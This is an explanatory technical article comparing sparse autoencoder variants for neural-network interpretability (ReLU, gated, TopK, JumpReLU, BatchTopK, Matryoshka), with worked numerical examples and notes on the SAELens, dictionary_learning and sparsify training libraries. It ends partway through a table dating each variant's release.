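# Shared sparse autoencoder code and the methods interpretability researchers adopted

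## What is a sparse dictionary, and what does a shared library for training one do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. When the larger network processes a piece of input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. The SAE rewrites the vector from one layer as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, took up SAEs around 2023. From 2024 they replaced the first design with a series of others, and most researchers trained these designs with a few shared code libraries.

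How much of the change in design was due to the code in those libraries, and how much to evidence from comparisons? Which other methods did researchers pass over because nobody had written ready-made code for them?

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron fired tells a researcher little about why. Interpretation would be easier if each neuron fired for one feature, as in the ideal image classifier described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,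 2022), where a neuron might respond only to the colour red or to a left-facing curve.

The usual explanation is superposition, which is still a hypothesis. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but the network may need to represent thousands of features. It can fit more of them by representing each feature as its own mixture of neurons and letting the mixtures overlap. Overlapping features interfere with each other, but the interference stays small as long as features are rare, because two overlapping ones are then seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important features when the features were dense, but stored more, with some interference, when they were sparse.

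Bricken and colleagues first tried to train language models without superposition. Even when they let only one neuron fire at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. Training favours such neurons because they can lower the loss. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model can predict the token exactly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7.

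That left taking the network apart after training. The aim is to write each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f(x) is the strength of that direction on this input. With more directions than dimensions, many different sums rebuild the same vector, so something has to choose among them. Take a plane and three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) equals 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, and it also equals 5 of the third alone. Sparsity picks the sum with one term. Finding the sparsest sum exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, so practical methods approximate.

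### The autoencoder and its measures

An SAE approximates with a single matrix multiplication. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the original design of Bricken and colleagues as follows, here with shorter symbols:

- encode: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
- decode: x̂ = Dz + b
- training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

E and D are weight matrices, b and c are offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the corresponding column of D is its dictionary direction. "Feature" still means a concept that a latent may or may not capture. Bricken and colleagues tried from 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons and closely studied a run with 4,096.

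The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the vector and its rebuilt copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations times a coefficient λ that the researcher picks. In the plane example, the penalty is 7λ for the two-term sum and 5λ for the one-term sum, so it favours the sparser one. The columns of D need a fixed length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and stretching D to match, without changing the reconstruction. The penalty also pulls every active latent below its proper value. Several later variants were designed to remove this bias, called shrinkage.

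Researchers care about L0, the average number of latents active per input. They penalize L1 instead because L0 is a count, which does not change smoothly, so ordinary gradient training cannot reduce it. A larger λ gives a lower L0 and a worse reconstruction. To compare two variants, researchers train each at several sparsity levels with the same number of latents, plot error against L0, and prefer the variant with the lower curve. Most variants do not let the user set L0 exactly, so Gao and colleagues interpolated between trained SAEs to compare them at the same L0 with TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents.

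A lower curve is a loose proxy metric. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no interesting structure. Bricken and colleagues report that they looked for an easily measured number to guide their training and found nothing satisfactory.

A second common test puts the rebuilt vectors back into the language model and measures how much worse it predicts text. Researchers often report the result as the percentage of loss recovered, where 0% is the model's loss with those activations set to zero. This percentage can make an SAE look better than it is. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, scores 98.2%, but by the measure they prefer, the same substitution leaves GPT-4 about as good as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

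Dead latents stop firing on any input and waste some of the SAE's width. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead when it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reduce the remaining error, and 7% of latents were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE. Bricken and colleagues had instead periodically reset dead latents to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly. The equations above omit these training methods, but a good deal of an SAE's quality seems to depend on them.

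### What a library supplies

The equations take a few lines of code, and most of the work is in other tasks, starting with preparing the data. An SAE trains on a language model's activations, so somebody has to run text through the model, record the vectors at the chosen layer and feed billions of them to the SAE. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors of 512 numbers, which would fill about 16 terabytes at four bytes a number. Vectors from neighbouring words also resemble each other, which can hurt training. The buffer in SAELens, the broadest of the libraries, therefore collects vectors from many documents, shuffles them, hands out half in batches and refills.

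A shared library also provides a trainer for each variant, along with settings such as learning rate, warm-up schedules and activation scaling. These settings matter more than they appear to. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* describes two ways to train a JumpReLU SAE, a variant in which each latent has its own learned threshold. One follows Anthropic and sets a parameter called the bandwidth to 2.0. The other follows Google DeepMind and sets it to 0.01, and in the maintainers' experience it needs 2 billion tokens or more to work well. The maintainers say the default settings may not be optimal for real SAEs, and suggest copying the configuration file of an SAE that someone has already uploaded. This is sensible advice for a newcomer, but it can also spread one person's settings to many projects without anyone testing them again.

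The rest of a library is routine code that researchers would otherwise write themselves. It logs reconstruction error, sparsity and dead latents during training, saves checkpoints, and stores the finished SAE in a format that other people can load with one command. SAELens also accepts an evaluator, a function that the trainer calls at intervals. The documentation's sample evaluator computes reconstruction error and L0 over ten batches, so a user who adds nothing to it gets these proxy metrics.

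### The main libraries

*SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) is meant for training SAEs, analysing them and producing insights for safer AI. It works closely with TransformerLens, a tool for examining the internals of language models, and can load pretrained SAEs such as Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set for its Gemma 2 models. Since version 6, it has had a separate class for each SAE variant. Its training guide labels the L1, TopK and gated designs "legacy" and the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs state of the art.

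Marks, Karvonen and Mueller took a simpler approach in *dictionary_learning*. Users copy the code into their own project, and each variant has one trainer file that follows the training procedure of the paper it came from. Karvonen recommends the library for experiments but says it has fewer features than SAELens and doesn't support training on several GPUs. Training six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, on activations from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 over 200 million tokens, took about six hours on a consumer graphics card and cost roughly $1.20.

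Comparing the share of live latents across libraries can be misleading, because the share depends on how many tokens each test uses. Marks and colleagues report that between 12% and 45% of latents are alive in the dictionaries they trained on the small model Pythia-70m, while Gao and colleagues report only 7% dead. But Marks and colleagues test on 8,192 tokens, and Gao and colleagues allow 10 million. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would almost certainly count as alive in the longer test, but would count as dead in the shorter one about nine times in ten.

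EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built its library around one method, TopK. It first called the library "sae" and later renamed it sparsify. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes a tool with few options that roughly follows the recipe of Gao and colleagues. (Transcoders are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input.) The library computes activations on the fly instead of storing them on disk, so it scales to very large models but has to recompute the activations for every new setting. It can also spread the SAEs for different layers over several GPUs. The developers consider TopK better than the older L1 penalty across the board and do not plan to support L1, so comparing the two requires a different library.

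Sparsify follows code from OpenAI. OpenAI's repository *Sparse autoencoders*, which accompanies the paper by Gao and colleagues, contains SAEs for the small model GPT-2, a viewer for their latents, and files with the model and the training loop. It is narrower in scope than SAELens. *Prisma* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for vision and video models, describes EleutherAI's code as an extension of this TopK code.

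Vision researchers also have *Overcomplete*, a compact library from Harvard's Kempner Institute, written mainly by Thomas Fel. Unusually, it offers older matrix-factorisation methods, such as non-negative matrix factorisation, alongside the SAE variants. For language models, its authors refer readers to sparsify, OpenAI's code and SAELens.

### When the method is not in the library

A researcher can also use a shared library to train a kind of SAE that it doesn't include. SAELens' *Creating Custom SAE Architectures* gives the example of a TopK SAE that must also rebuild its input from only the first 1,024 latents, and again from only the first 4,096. The researcher writes a configuration class with one new field and a training class that replaces one method, in which a short loop adds the extra errors to the loss, then registers the result with one call. The library's existing code handles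 activations, logging and checkpoints. If the finished SAE also computes its latents in a new way, the researcher needs to write a second class for use after training, and sometimes custom export code.

Karvonen estimates that adding a new SAE type to dictionary_learning takes a single file of about 350 lines. Overcomplete requires less code when only the loss changes, because the user passes in their own loss function.

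A small change to an SAE takes about an afternoon in any of these libraries. The libraries save less work the further a method departs from their shared pattern of encoding a vector, decoding it and taking a gradient step. An iterative solver, which finds each sparse code over several steps, fits that pattern less easily, and a method that does not decompose activation vectors gets almost no benefit from them.

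### Three meanings of "adopted"

The claim that the field adopted a variant can mean different things. In the most demanding sense, it means that new projects train the variant. This is the sense in which the variants a library offers and its defaults could plausibly influence what researchers choose. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) uses an SAE implementation taken from dictionary_learning.

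A variant can also spread through pretrained weights. Someone who loads Gemma Scope through SAELens is using JumpReLU SAEs because Google DeepMind chose them, and may never have considered another variant. SAELens also saves a finished BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE, so that the SAE no longer needs a whole batch of inputs to decide which latents are active. A tally of stored SAEs by type would therefore count some SAEs trained with BatchTopK as JumpReLU.

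Finally, a method can be adopted as a baseline that new papers have to beat. Karvonen and his co-developers supply reproducible baselines on two language models, tied to SAEBench, the most used shared evaluation suite for SAEs on language models. This makes some comparisons much easier to run than others. Use as a baseline is weak evidence that researchers think highly of a method. Gao and colleagues used the ReLU design with its L1 penalty as a baseline because they meant to replace it.

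## How do the ReLU, gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka variants work?

All six variants encode and decode with the same kind of matrix multiplication, but they differ in the rule that decides which latents stay on and in the loss used to train that rule. A library can therefore add most of them with small changes to existing code, though some changes are much harder to get right than others.

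The encoder first gives each latent a raw number, its pre-activation. E and D are the weight matrices and b and c the offsets, as in the original design:

- pre-activations: u = E(x − b) + c
- latents: z = the variant's rule applied to u
- reconstruction: x̂ = Dz + b

This example uses an SAE with four latents. Input A produces the pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2), and input B produces (0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0). For simplicity, we assume that the four dictionary directions are perpendicular and that each pre-activation equals the true strength of its direction in the input. Leaving out a latent of strength a then adds a² to the squared error. A real SAE has more directions than dimensions, so the directions overlap and this rule is not exact.

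### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The original design keeps every positive pre-activation:

- z = ReLU(u)
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

In the example, ReLU alone keeps four latents for A and three for B, which is hardly sparse. Sparsity has to come from the L1 penalty, which changes E and c during training until weak pre-activations drop below zero.

The same penalty also pulls strong latents down. Take one latent whose direction has strength a in the input, and let f be the activation the SAE gives it. This latent's share of the loss is

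(a − f)² + λf

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, and setting it to zero gives

f = a − λ/2

With a = 3 and λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at an activation of 2.8. The correct value of 3.0 gives an error of 0 and a penalty of 1.2, while 2.8 gives an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 1.12, for a total of 1.16. Training therefore pushes activations below their correct values, a bias called shrinkage. It subtracts the same 0.2 from every active latent, so weak latents lose a larger fraction of their strength, and a latent with a strength of 0.2 or less is set to zero.

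With λ = 0.4, the latents for A become (2.8, 1.0, 0.7, 0) and those for B become (0.6, 0.1, 0, 0). Five latents are on across the two inputs, and the total squared error is 0.25. Shrinkage causes 0.20 of that, and the other 0.05 comes from the two weak latents that the penalty switched off.

Researchers have measured the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty in real SAEs in two ways. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, computed a score that equals 1 when reconstructions are the right size and falls below 1 when they are too small. ReLU SAEs scored below 1, and the score fell further as the L1 coefficient λ grew. Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the set of active latents in trained SAEs, then searched for activation values that improved reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the search raised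 the activations on average, as expected if the L1 penalty had pushed them too low.

Correcting the activation sizes afterwards doesn't fully fix the SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained ReLU SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to their own design. They conclude that the L1 penalty also makes the SAE learn worse directions, which rescaling can't fix.

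A ReLU SAE adds little code beyond the penalty and a step that resets every dictionary direction to length one after each update. Researchers at Anthropic later removed the need for that step by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

### Gated SAEs

A ReLU encoder does two jobs with one number. The sign of the pre-activation determines whether the latent is on, and its size determines how strongly. The first job needs the penalty, and the second suffers from it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave each job its own path:

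- gate: g = G(x − b) + c₁
- magnitude: m = ReLU(M(x − b) + c₂)
- z = m where g is above zero, and 0 elsewhere
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂′‖²

In the last term, x̂′ is a second reconstruction, which the decoder builds from ReLU(g) instead of z.

Suppose the magnitude path in the example produces the usual pre-activations and each gate value is 1.0 lower. For input A the gate values are (2.0, 0.2, −0.1, −0.8), so two gates open and the output is (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0). The L1 penalty applies to the gate values 2.0 and 0.2, not to the outputs 3.0 and 1.2. For input B, all four gates stay shut.

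The third term is necessary because the gate is a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. Its gradient therefore doesn't show whether opening a gate would have improved the reconstruction. Without the third term, only the penalty would train the gate's offset c₁, and it would always push the gate towards closing. The third term requires the gate values themselves to give a decent reconstruction, so training also pushes a gate to open when its direction is present.

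The penalty shrinks the gate values. Training the decoder on them would carry this bias into the dictionary, so the second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried unfreezing it and got worse results.

A second full encoder matrix would add 50% to the SAE's parameters. Gated SAEs avoid this by making each row of M the matching row of G times a learned scale. Each latent then uses the same encoder direction on both paths and needs only two extra parameters. Untying the matrices gave slightly worse results. The second pass through the decoder still adds about 50% to the compute for each training step, but total training time grows by much less, since most of it usually goes to producing or loading the language model's activations.

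With tied weights, the gate and the magnitude are both computed by scaling and shifting the same number, so the gate opens exactly when the magnitude's pre-activation passes a threshold, which is 1.0 in the example. A tied gated SAE is therefore mathematically the same as a ReLU encoder with a separate threshold for each latent. JumpReLU uses this threshold directly and trains it without an extra reconstruction.

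### TopK

TopK drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents. Gao and colleagues took the idea from the k-sparse autoencoders that Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013:

- z = the k largest entries of E(x − b), with the rest set to 0
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

The second loss term deals with dead latents. With k = 2, input A becomes (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) and input B becomes (0.8, 0.3, 0, 0). This drops activations of 0.9 and 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so the total squared error is 0.86, with four latents active across the two inputs.

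The formula has no offset c. Gao and colleagues found that including one made training converge slightly faster but didn't change the final error. Their code also applies a ReLU after the selection to rule out negative activations, although the k largest entries are almost always positive for reasonable values of k.

TopK doesn't penalize the activations it keeps, so it shouldn't cause shrinkage. When Gao and colleagues searched for better activation values in TopK SAEs, the changes were small, and increases roughly balanced decreases. The user also sets L0 directly through k, so two TopK SAEs with the same k are easy to compare.

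Selecting the largest entries creates a different problem. Gradients reach only the latents that made the selection, so a latent that always falls just short gets no signal that could improve it, and it can stay dead for the rest of training. The extra loss term, which Gao and colleagues call AuxK, gives these latents something to learn from. It works in four steps:

1. The code flags the dead latents, typically by the 10-million-token rule.
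2. It computes the error that the live latents leave, e = x − x̂.
3. Among the dead latents only, it picks those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and decodes them into an estimate ê of that error.
4. It adds the squared distance between e and ê to the loss with a small weight α, typically 1/32.

In the example, TopK leaves A with an error of 0.9 along the third direction and 0.2 along the fourth. A dead latent that points partly along the third direction now receives a gradient that turns it closer to that direction. Over many inputs, the latent may come to activate strongly enough to enter the top k, and it then trains normally.

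AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training, because it reuses the encoder's output. Gao and colleagues found training fairly insensitive to the exact values 512 and 1/32. They also report that at large scale the term very occasionally became NaN, which they replaced with zero to keep the run from collapsing. Library users get such safeguards automatically, whereas someone who codes TopK from the formula alone would have to discover the problem.

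Some architectures developed after plain TopK still use the AuxK method. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses it in transcoders that write to several layers, picking the strongest dead latents from all layers at once. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) extends it to latents that fire too rarely but are not yet dead.

TopK's main limitation is that every input gets exactly k latents. In the example, the SAE keeps B's 0.3 but drops A's 0.9. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their design and suggested fixing the average number of active latents instead.

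### JumpReLU and its hand-written gradient

JumpReLU gives each latent i its own learned threshold θᵢ:

- zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ is above θᵢ, and 0 otherwise
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The penalty is proportional to ‖z‖₀, the number of active latents, and doesn't depend on the size of their activations. With every threshold at 1.0, input A keeps activations of 3.0 and 1.2, and input B keeps none, so the SAE rebuilds B from the offset b alone. The two active latents for A add 2λ to the loss, λ each regardless of size, so the penalty doesn't shrink them.

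A ReLU encoder can also ignore weak pre-activations, but only by lowering that latent's entry in c, which lowers the same latent on every other input. To zero A's 0.9, it would have to lower the third latent's entry by 0.9, and that latent would then read 2.1 on an input where it should read 3.0. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives this as the main reason for a separate threshold.

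The simple example also shows where a threshold should be. Keeping a latent of strength a removes a² of squared error and adds λ of penalty, so it lowers the loss when a is above √λ. With λ = 1, the best threshold is 1.0. Keeping A's 1.2 removes 1.44 of error and adds 1 of penalty, while keeping its 0.9 would remove only 0.81 for the same penalty.

Ordinary gradient descent can't learn this threshold because the loss has zero slope with respect to it almost everywhere. If the third latent's threshold moves from 1.0 to 0.95, A's pre-activation of 0.9 is still below it, so the loss doesn't change. When the threshold crosses 0.9, the loss jumps.

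Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by looking at the average loss over all inputs. Among millions of inputs, some will have a pre-activation right at the threshold, so a small move always switches a few of them on or off, and the average changes smoothly. They derive its slope for a latent with direction d:

slope = (average of 2θ d·(x − x̂) over inputs at the threshold, minus λ) × density of inputs at the threshold

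The first part measures how fast the reconstruction error grows as a rising threshold cuts off useful activations, and λ measures how fast the penalty falls. The threshold settles where the two rates are equal. The density matters because moving a threshold has little effect if few inputs are near it.

To estimate this slope during training, the code uses a straight-through estimator. In the forward pass it computes the true step. In the backward pass it replaces the step's useless derivative with an invented one, which is non-zero only when the pre-activation lies within a narrow window around the threshold:

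- derivative of the count with respect to θ: −1/ε if u is within ε/2 of θ, otherwise 0
- derivative of the activation with respect to θ: −θ/ε if u is within ε/2 of θ, otherwise 0

The width of the window, ε, is called the bandwidth. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that averaging these invented derivatives over a batch approximates the true slope by kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method for estimating how common a value is by counting the observations close to it.

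With thresholds of 1.0, λ = 1 and a bandwidth of 0.5, the window runs from 0.75 to 1.25, and three of the eight pre-activations fall inside it. Each contributes (2θ d·(x − x̂) − λ)/ε to the slope for its own latent's threshold:

- A's second latent (1.2) is on, so no error remains along its direction. It contributes (0 − 1)/0.5 = −2, which pushes its threshold up.
- A's third latent (0.9) is off and leaves an error of 0.9. It contributes (1.8 − 1)/0.5 = 1.6, which pushes its threshold down.
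- B's first latent (0.8) is also off. It contributes (1.6 − 1)/0.5 = 1.2, which pushes its threshold down too.

These signals are right only on average, and any single one can be wrong. The second latent should be active on input A, since it reduces the error by 1.44 for a penalty of 1, but its threshold goes up. Inputs just above the threshold contribute about 0 − 1 and inputs just below it about 2 − 1 (before dividing by ε), so equal numbers of both cancel out, as they should when the threshold is already at its best value.

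A wide bandwidth biases the estimate by including inputs that carry little information about the threshold, while a narrow one makes it noisy by leaving few inputs to average over. This design therefore needs a lot of data. With a bandwidth of 0.001, none of the eight pre-activations in the example would fall inside the window, so no threshold would move.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 0.001 for both the bandwidth and the starting thresholds, but only after rescaling the activations so that their mean squared length was 1. They report that the same settings then work quite reliably across models and layers. The effect of a bandwidth depends on the scale of the activations, so using 0.001 without the rescaling amounts to using a different setting. If L0 has not come down by the end of training, SAELens' maintainers suggest raising the bandwidth and possibly the starting thresholds.

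JumpReLU therefore needs a hand-written backward pass, which the earlier variants don't. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give pseudo-code that trains the logarithm of each threshold, so that thresholds stay positive. It also sets negative pre-activations to zero before applying the threshold, because a threshold smaller than half the bandwidth would otherwise let negative pre-activations into the window and distort the gradient.

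In exchange, the design needs no auxiliary loss, and it decides separately whether each latent is active, whereas TopK has to partly sort all the latents for every input. A fast approximation makes the sorting less of a drawback. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their TopK SAEs with one and got results similar to those from exact sorting.

With the basic loss, the user sets λ rather than L0, and has to train several SAEs to hit a target L0. The same paper offers an alternative penalty, λ(L0/target − 1)², which pulls L0 towards a target the user picks. The SAEs trained this way ended up close to their targets, with a similar trade-off between error and sparsity. SAELens also supports a later version of the loss from Anthropic, which has more settings.

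### BatchTopK

BatchTopK shares out a fixed number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs:

- z = the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs, with the rest set to 0
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* to remove TopK's requirement that every input use exactly k latents. Its loss is the same as TopK's, including the AuxK term.

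If inputs A and B are in one batch with k = 2, BatchTopK may keep four latents in total. The four largest pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, so A gets three latents and B gets one. The SAE leaves out 0.2 for A, and 0.3 and 0.1 for B, for a total squared error of 0.14. TopK had an error of 0.86 with the same number of active latents. The size of the reduction depends on the numbers in this example, but BatchTopK's error is never higher than TopK's if the latents' directions are perpendicular, because keeping the largest values across the batch leaves the smallest possible total error.

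*Adaptive Sparse Allocation* describes the choice of active latents as a budget of matches between tokens and latents. TopK divides this budget evenly among tokens, while BatchTopK lets tokens with more to represent take a larger share. Bussmann and colleagues checked that this happens in a trained SAE and found that it activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The cluster of tokens with very few active latents came from the special token that marks the beginning of a text, which makes sense because its activations carry little information.

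With BatchTopK, the user sets the average L0 by choosing k. For the JumpReLU SAEs in their comparison, Bussmann and colleagues had to search for penalty weights that would give an L0 of about 16, 32 and 64. These were 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each model needed different weights, whereas k = 32 gives an average L0 of 32 on both.

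### Turning a trained BatchTopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE

A drawback of BatchTopK is that the latents an input keeps depend on the rest of the batch. Input A keeps three latents when batched with B, but only two when batched with a copy of itself, because the two 3.0s and the two 1.2s use up the budget of four. This is tolerable in training, but a researcher who wants to know which latents fire on a sentence needs a result that doesn't depend on the batch.

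Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold after training. They record the smallest activation kept in each of several batches and use the average as the threshold. At inference, the SAE keeps every pre-activation above the threshold and sets the rest to zero. This is the JumpReLU rule, with one threshold shared by all latents instead of one for each.

In the example, the smallest activation kept is 0.8 in the batch of A and B, and 1.2 in the batch with two copies of A. The average is 1.0, so the converted SAE keeps two latents for A and none for B, as the JumpReLU SAE with thresholds of 1.0 did. Across the four inputs in these two batches, the conversion lowers the average L0 from k = 2 to 1.5.

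This gap comes from the tiny batches. Bussmann and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096 tokens, so with k = 32 each batch keeps 131,072 activations, and the smallest one kept should vary little between batches. A user who depends on an exact L0 should still measure it again after conversion.

Gao and colleagues had already tried a similar swap with ordinary TopK SAEs, replacing the top-k rule after training with a fixed threshold. This worked as well as TopK when the threshold gave an L0 below the one used in training, but worse when L0 was higher. They also found that a TopK SAE in some sense overfits to its k. Keeping a few more latents than in training helps slightly, but keeping many more makes the reconstruction substantially worse. Training on the sum of the loss at k and an eighth of the loss at 4k fixed both problems, but slightly increased the error at k.

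BatchTopK SAEs are now routinely converted to use a threshold at inference. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the batch rule in training and a threshold at inference for every SAE in the paper. The conversion takes little code in a library, which only has to keep a running estimate of the threshold during training and save it with the weights.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The variants above all aim to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer latents. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address a problem that sparsity itself causes and better reconstruction doesn't solve. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on a small language model that had learned from children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she",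 "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent fired only on that name.

Researchers call this feature absorption. A person who reads the general latent's activations would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name. A related problem is feature splitting, in which the general latent disappears and only narrow ones remain, such as separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

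Absorption lets an SAE use fewer active latents. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of strength 1, one for female words and one for the name itself. The SAE can use one latent for each, for an L0 of 2. It can also learn a single "Lily" latent that points along their sum and leave the female-words latent off, for an L0 of 1. Both give a perfect reconstruction, so any sparsity rule favors the second.

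The Matryoshka design puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the input without help from the others:

- z = any sparse rule applied to u; on Gemma 2, Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK
- loss = the sum, over several widths m, of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², plus the AuxK term

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the largest m covers the whole SAE. In the "Lily" case, suppose the general latent is among the first m and the "Lily" latent is not. If the general latent stays off, the inner reconstruction misses both directions and has an error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1. The loss therefore penalizes absorption, which encourages the general latent to keep firing on "Lily".

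The running example uses widths of 2 and 4 on the batch of A and B. BatchTopK again keeps (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0) for A and (0.8, 0, 0, 0) for B. At width 4 the errors are 0.04 and 0.10, as before. At width 2 the SAE can't use A's third latent, so A's error rises to 0.85, while B's stays at 0.10. The loss is the sum of all four errors, 1.09. The first two latents contribute to both reconstructions and the last two only to the full one, which pushes broad, frequent features towards the front of the list.

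Bussmann and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data in which "child" features only ever occur together with their "parent", just as every comma is also a punctuation mark. The parent's latent turned off whenever a child was present in a standard SAE, but stayed on in the Matryoshka SAE. They built the data to produce absorption, so this only shows that the mechanism works where the problem exists. On Gemma 2, the design also reduced absorption but had somewhat higher reconstruction error.

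The user either sets the widths of the nested levels once before training or has them drawn at random for each batch. SAELens' maintainers warn against making the inner levels very narrow. Narrow levels worsen feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes features that tend to occur together into one latent, and Matryoshka SAEs are already more prone to this than ordinary ones. The maintainers also say that the extra reconstructions lengthen training, though Bussmann and colleagues call the increase modest and say that it depends on the number of levels.

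*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on synthetic data, reports more dead latents at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, even with an auxiliary loss. Many of these latents do fire, but so rarely that they count as dead, which suggests that training has settled into a poor solution. An auxiliary loss adapted to the nested levels of Matryoshka SAEs reduced the number of dead latents and gave better SAEs. The plain AuxK term, which developers can copy from TopK code, is therefore probably not the best choice for Matryoshka SAEs.

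Like BatchTopK, a Matryoshka SAE uses a fixed threshold at inference. Bussmann and colleagues set it on training data to keep the average L0 at its intended value, which avoids the drift in the small example above. Implementing a Matryoshka SAE adds a loop over the widths to a BatchTopK trainer and needs no new activation function or gradient.

### What the user has to tune

Every variant needs a width, a learning rate and a way of scaling the activations, and the settings that differ mostly control sparsity. Penalty weights take more work to tune than k because their effect depends on the model, the layer and the scaling. For their ReLU baseline on GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues tried five penalty weights and four learning rates. SAELens defaults to k = 100 for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, which may be a poor choice for a given layer, but the user knows what L0 to expect.

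| Variant | Main sparsity setting | Other settings specific to the variant | Can the user set L0 directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Penalty weight λ on activation size | Warm-up period for λ; resampling schedule for dead latents | No |
| Gated | Penalty weight λ on gate values | Warm-up period for λ; resampling schedule for dead latents in the original recipe | No |
| TopK | k | AuxK settings: number of dead latents to use, weight, and how long before a latent counts as dead | Yes, for every input |
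| JumpReLU | Penalty weight λ on the number of active latents | Bandwidth ε; starting thresholds; warm-up period for λ | Only with the target-L0 penalty, and then approximately |
| BatchTopK | k | AuxK settings; number of batches for estimating the inference threshold | Yes, as an average in training |
| Matryoshka (with BatchTopK) | k | Nested widths, fixed or random; AuxK settings; inference threshold | Yes, as an average in training |

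## When did each variant get a paper, library code, released dictionaries and users?

The six variants came out between October 2023 and the end of 2024. The shared libraries later added support for them in a different order and at uneven speed. SAELens users could download trained TopK and JumpReLU SAEs months before they could train their own.

The dates of SAELens versions below come from piwheels' *sae-lens*, a page in a Python package index. The changes in each version come from copies of the project's release notes. For 2024 I used Safety's *Sae-lens*, from a company that checks packages for security holes, and for 2025 I used *Releases* (2025) from Decode Research, the organisation that now hosts SAELens. The main record for dictionary_learning is GitHub's *Releases* (2025), which covers that library's first packaged version. "By" before a date means that it is the latest possible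 date.

| Variant | First paper or post | Authors' own code | Training in SAELens | Training in dictionary_learning | Early release of trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | October 2023 | None from Anthropic; Neel Nanda wrote an open replication | By 6 April 2024 | By March 2024 | 19 SAEs for Pythia-70m |
| Gated | April 2024 | Pseudo-code in the paper | After 29 May 2024, probably by 23 October 2024 | By 12 February 2025 | Single SAEs from individuals |
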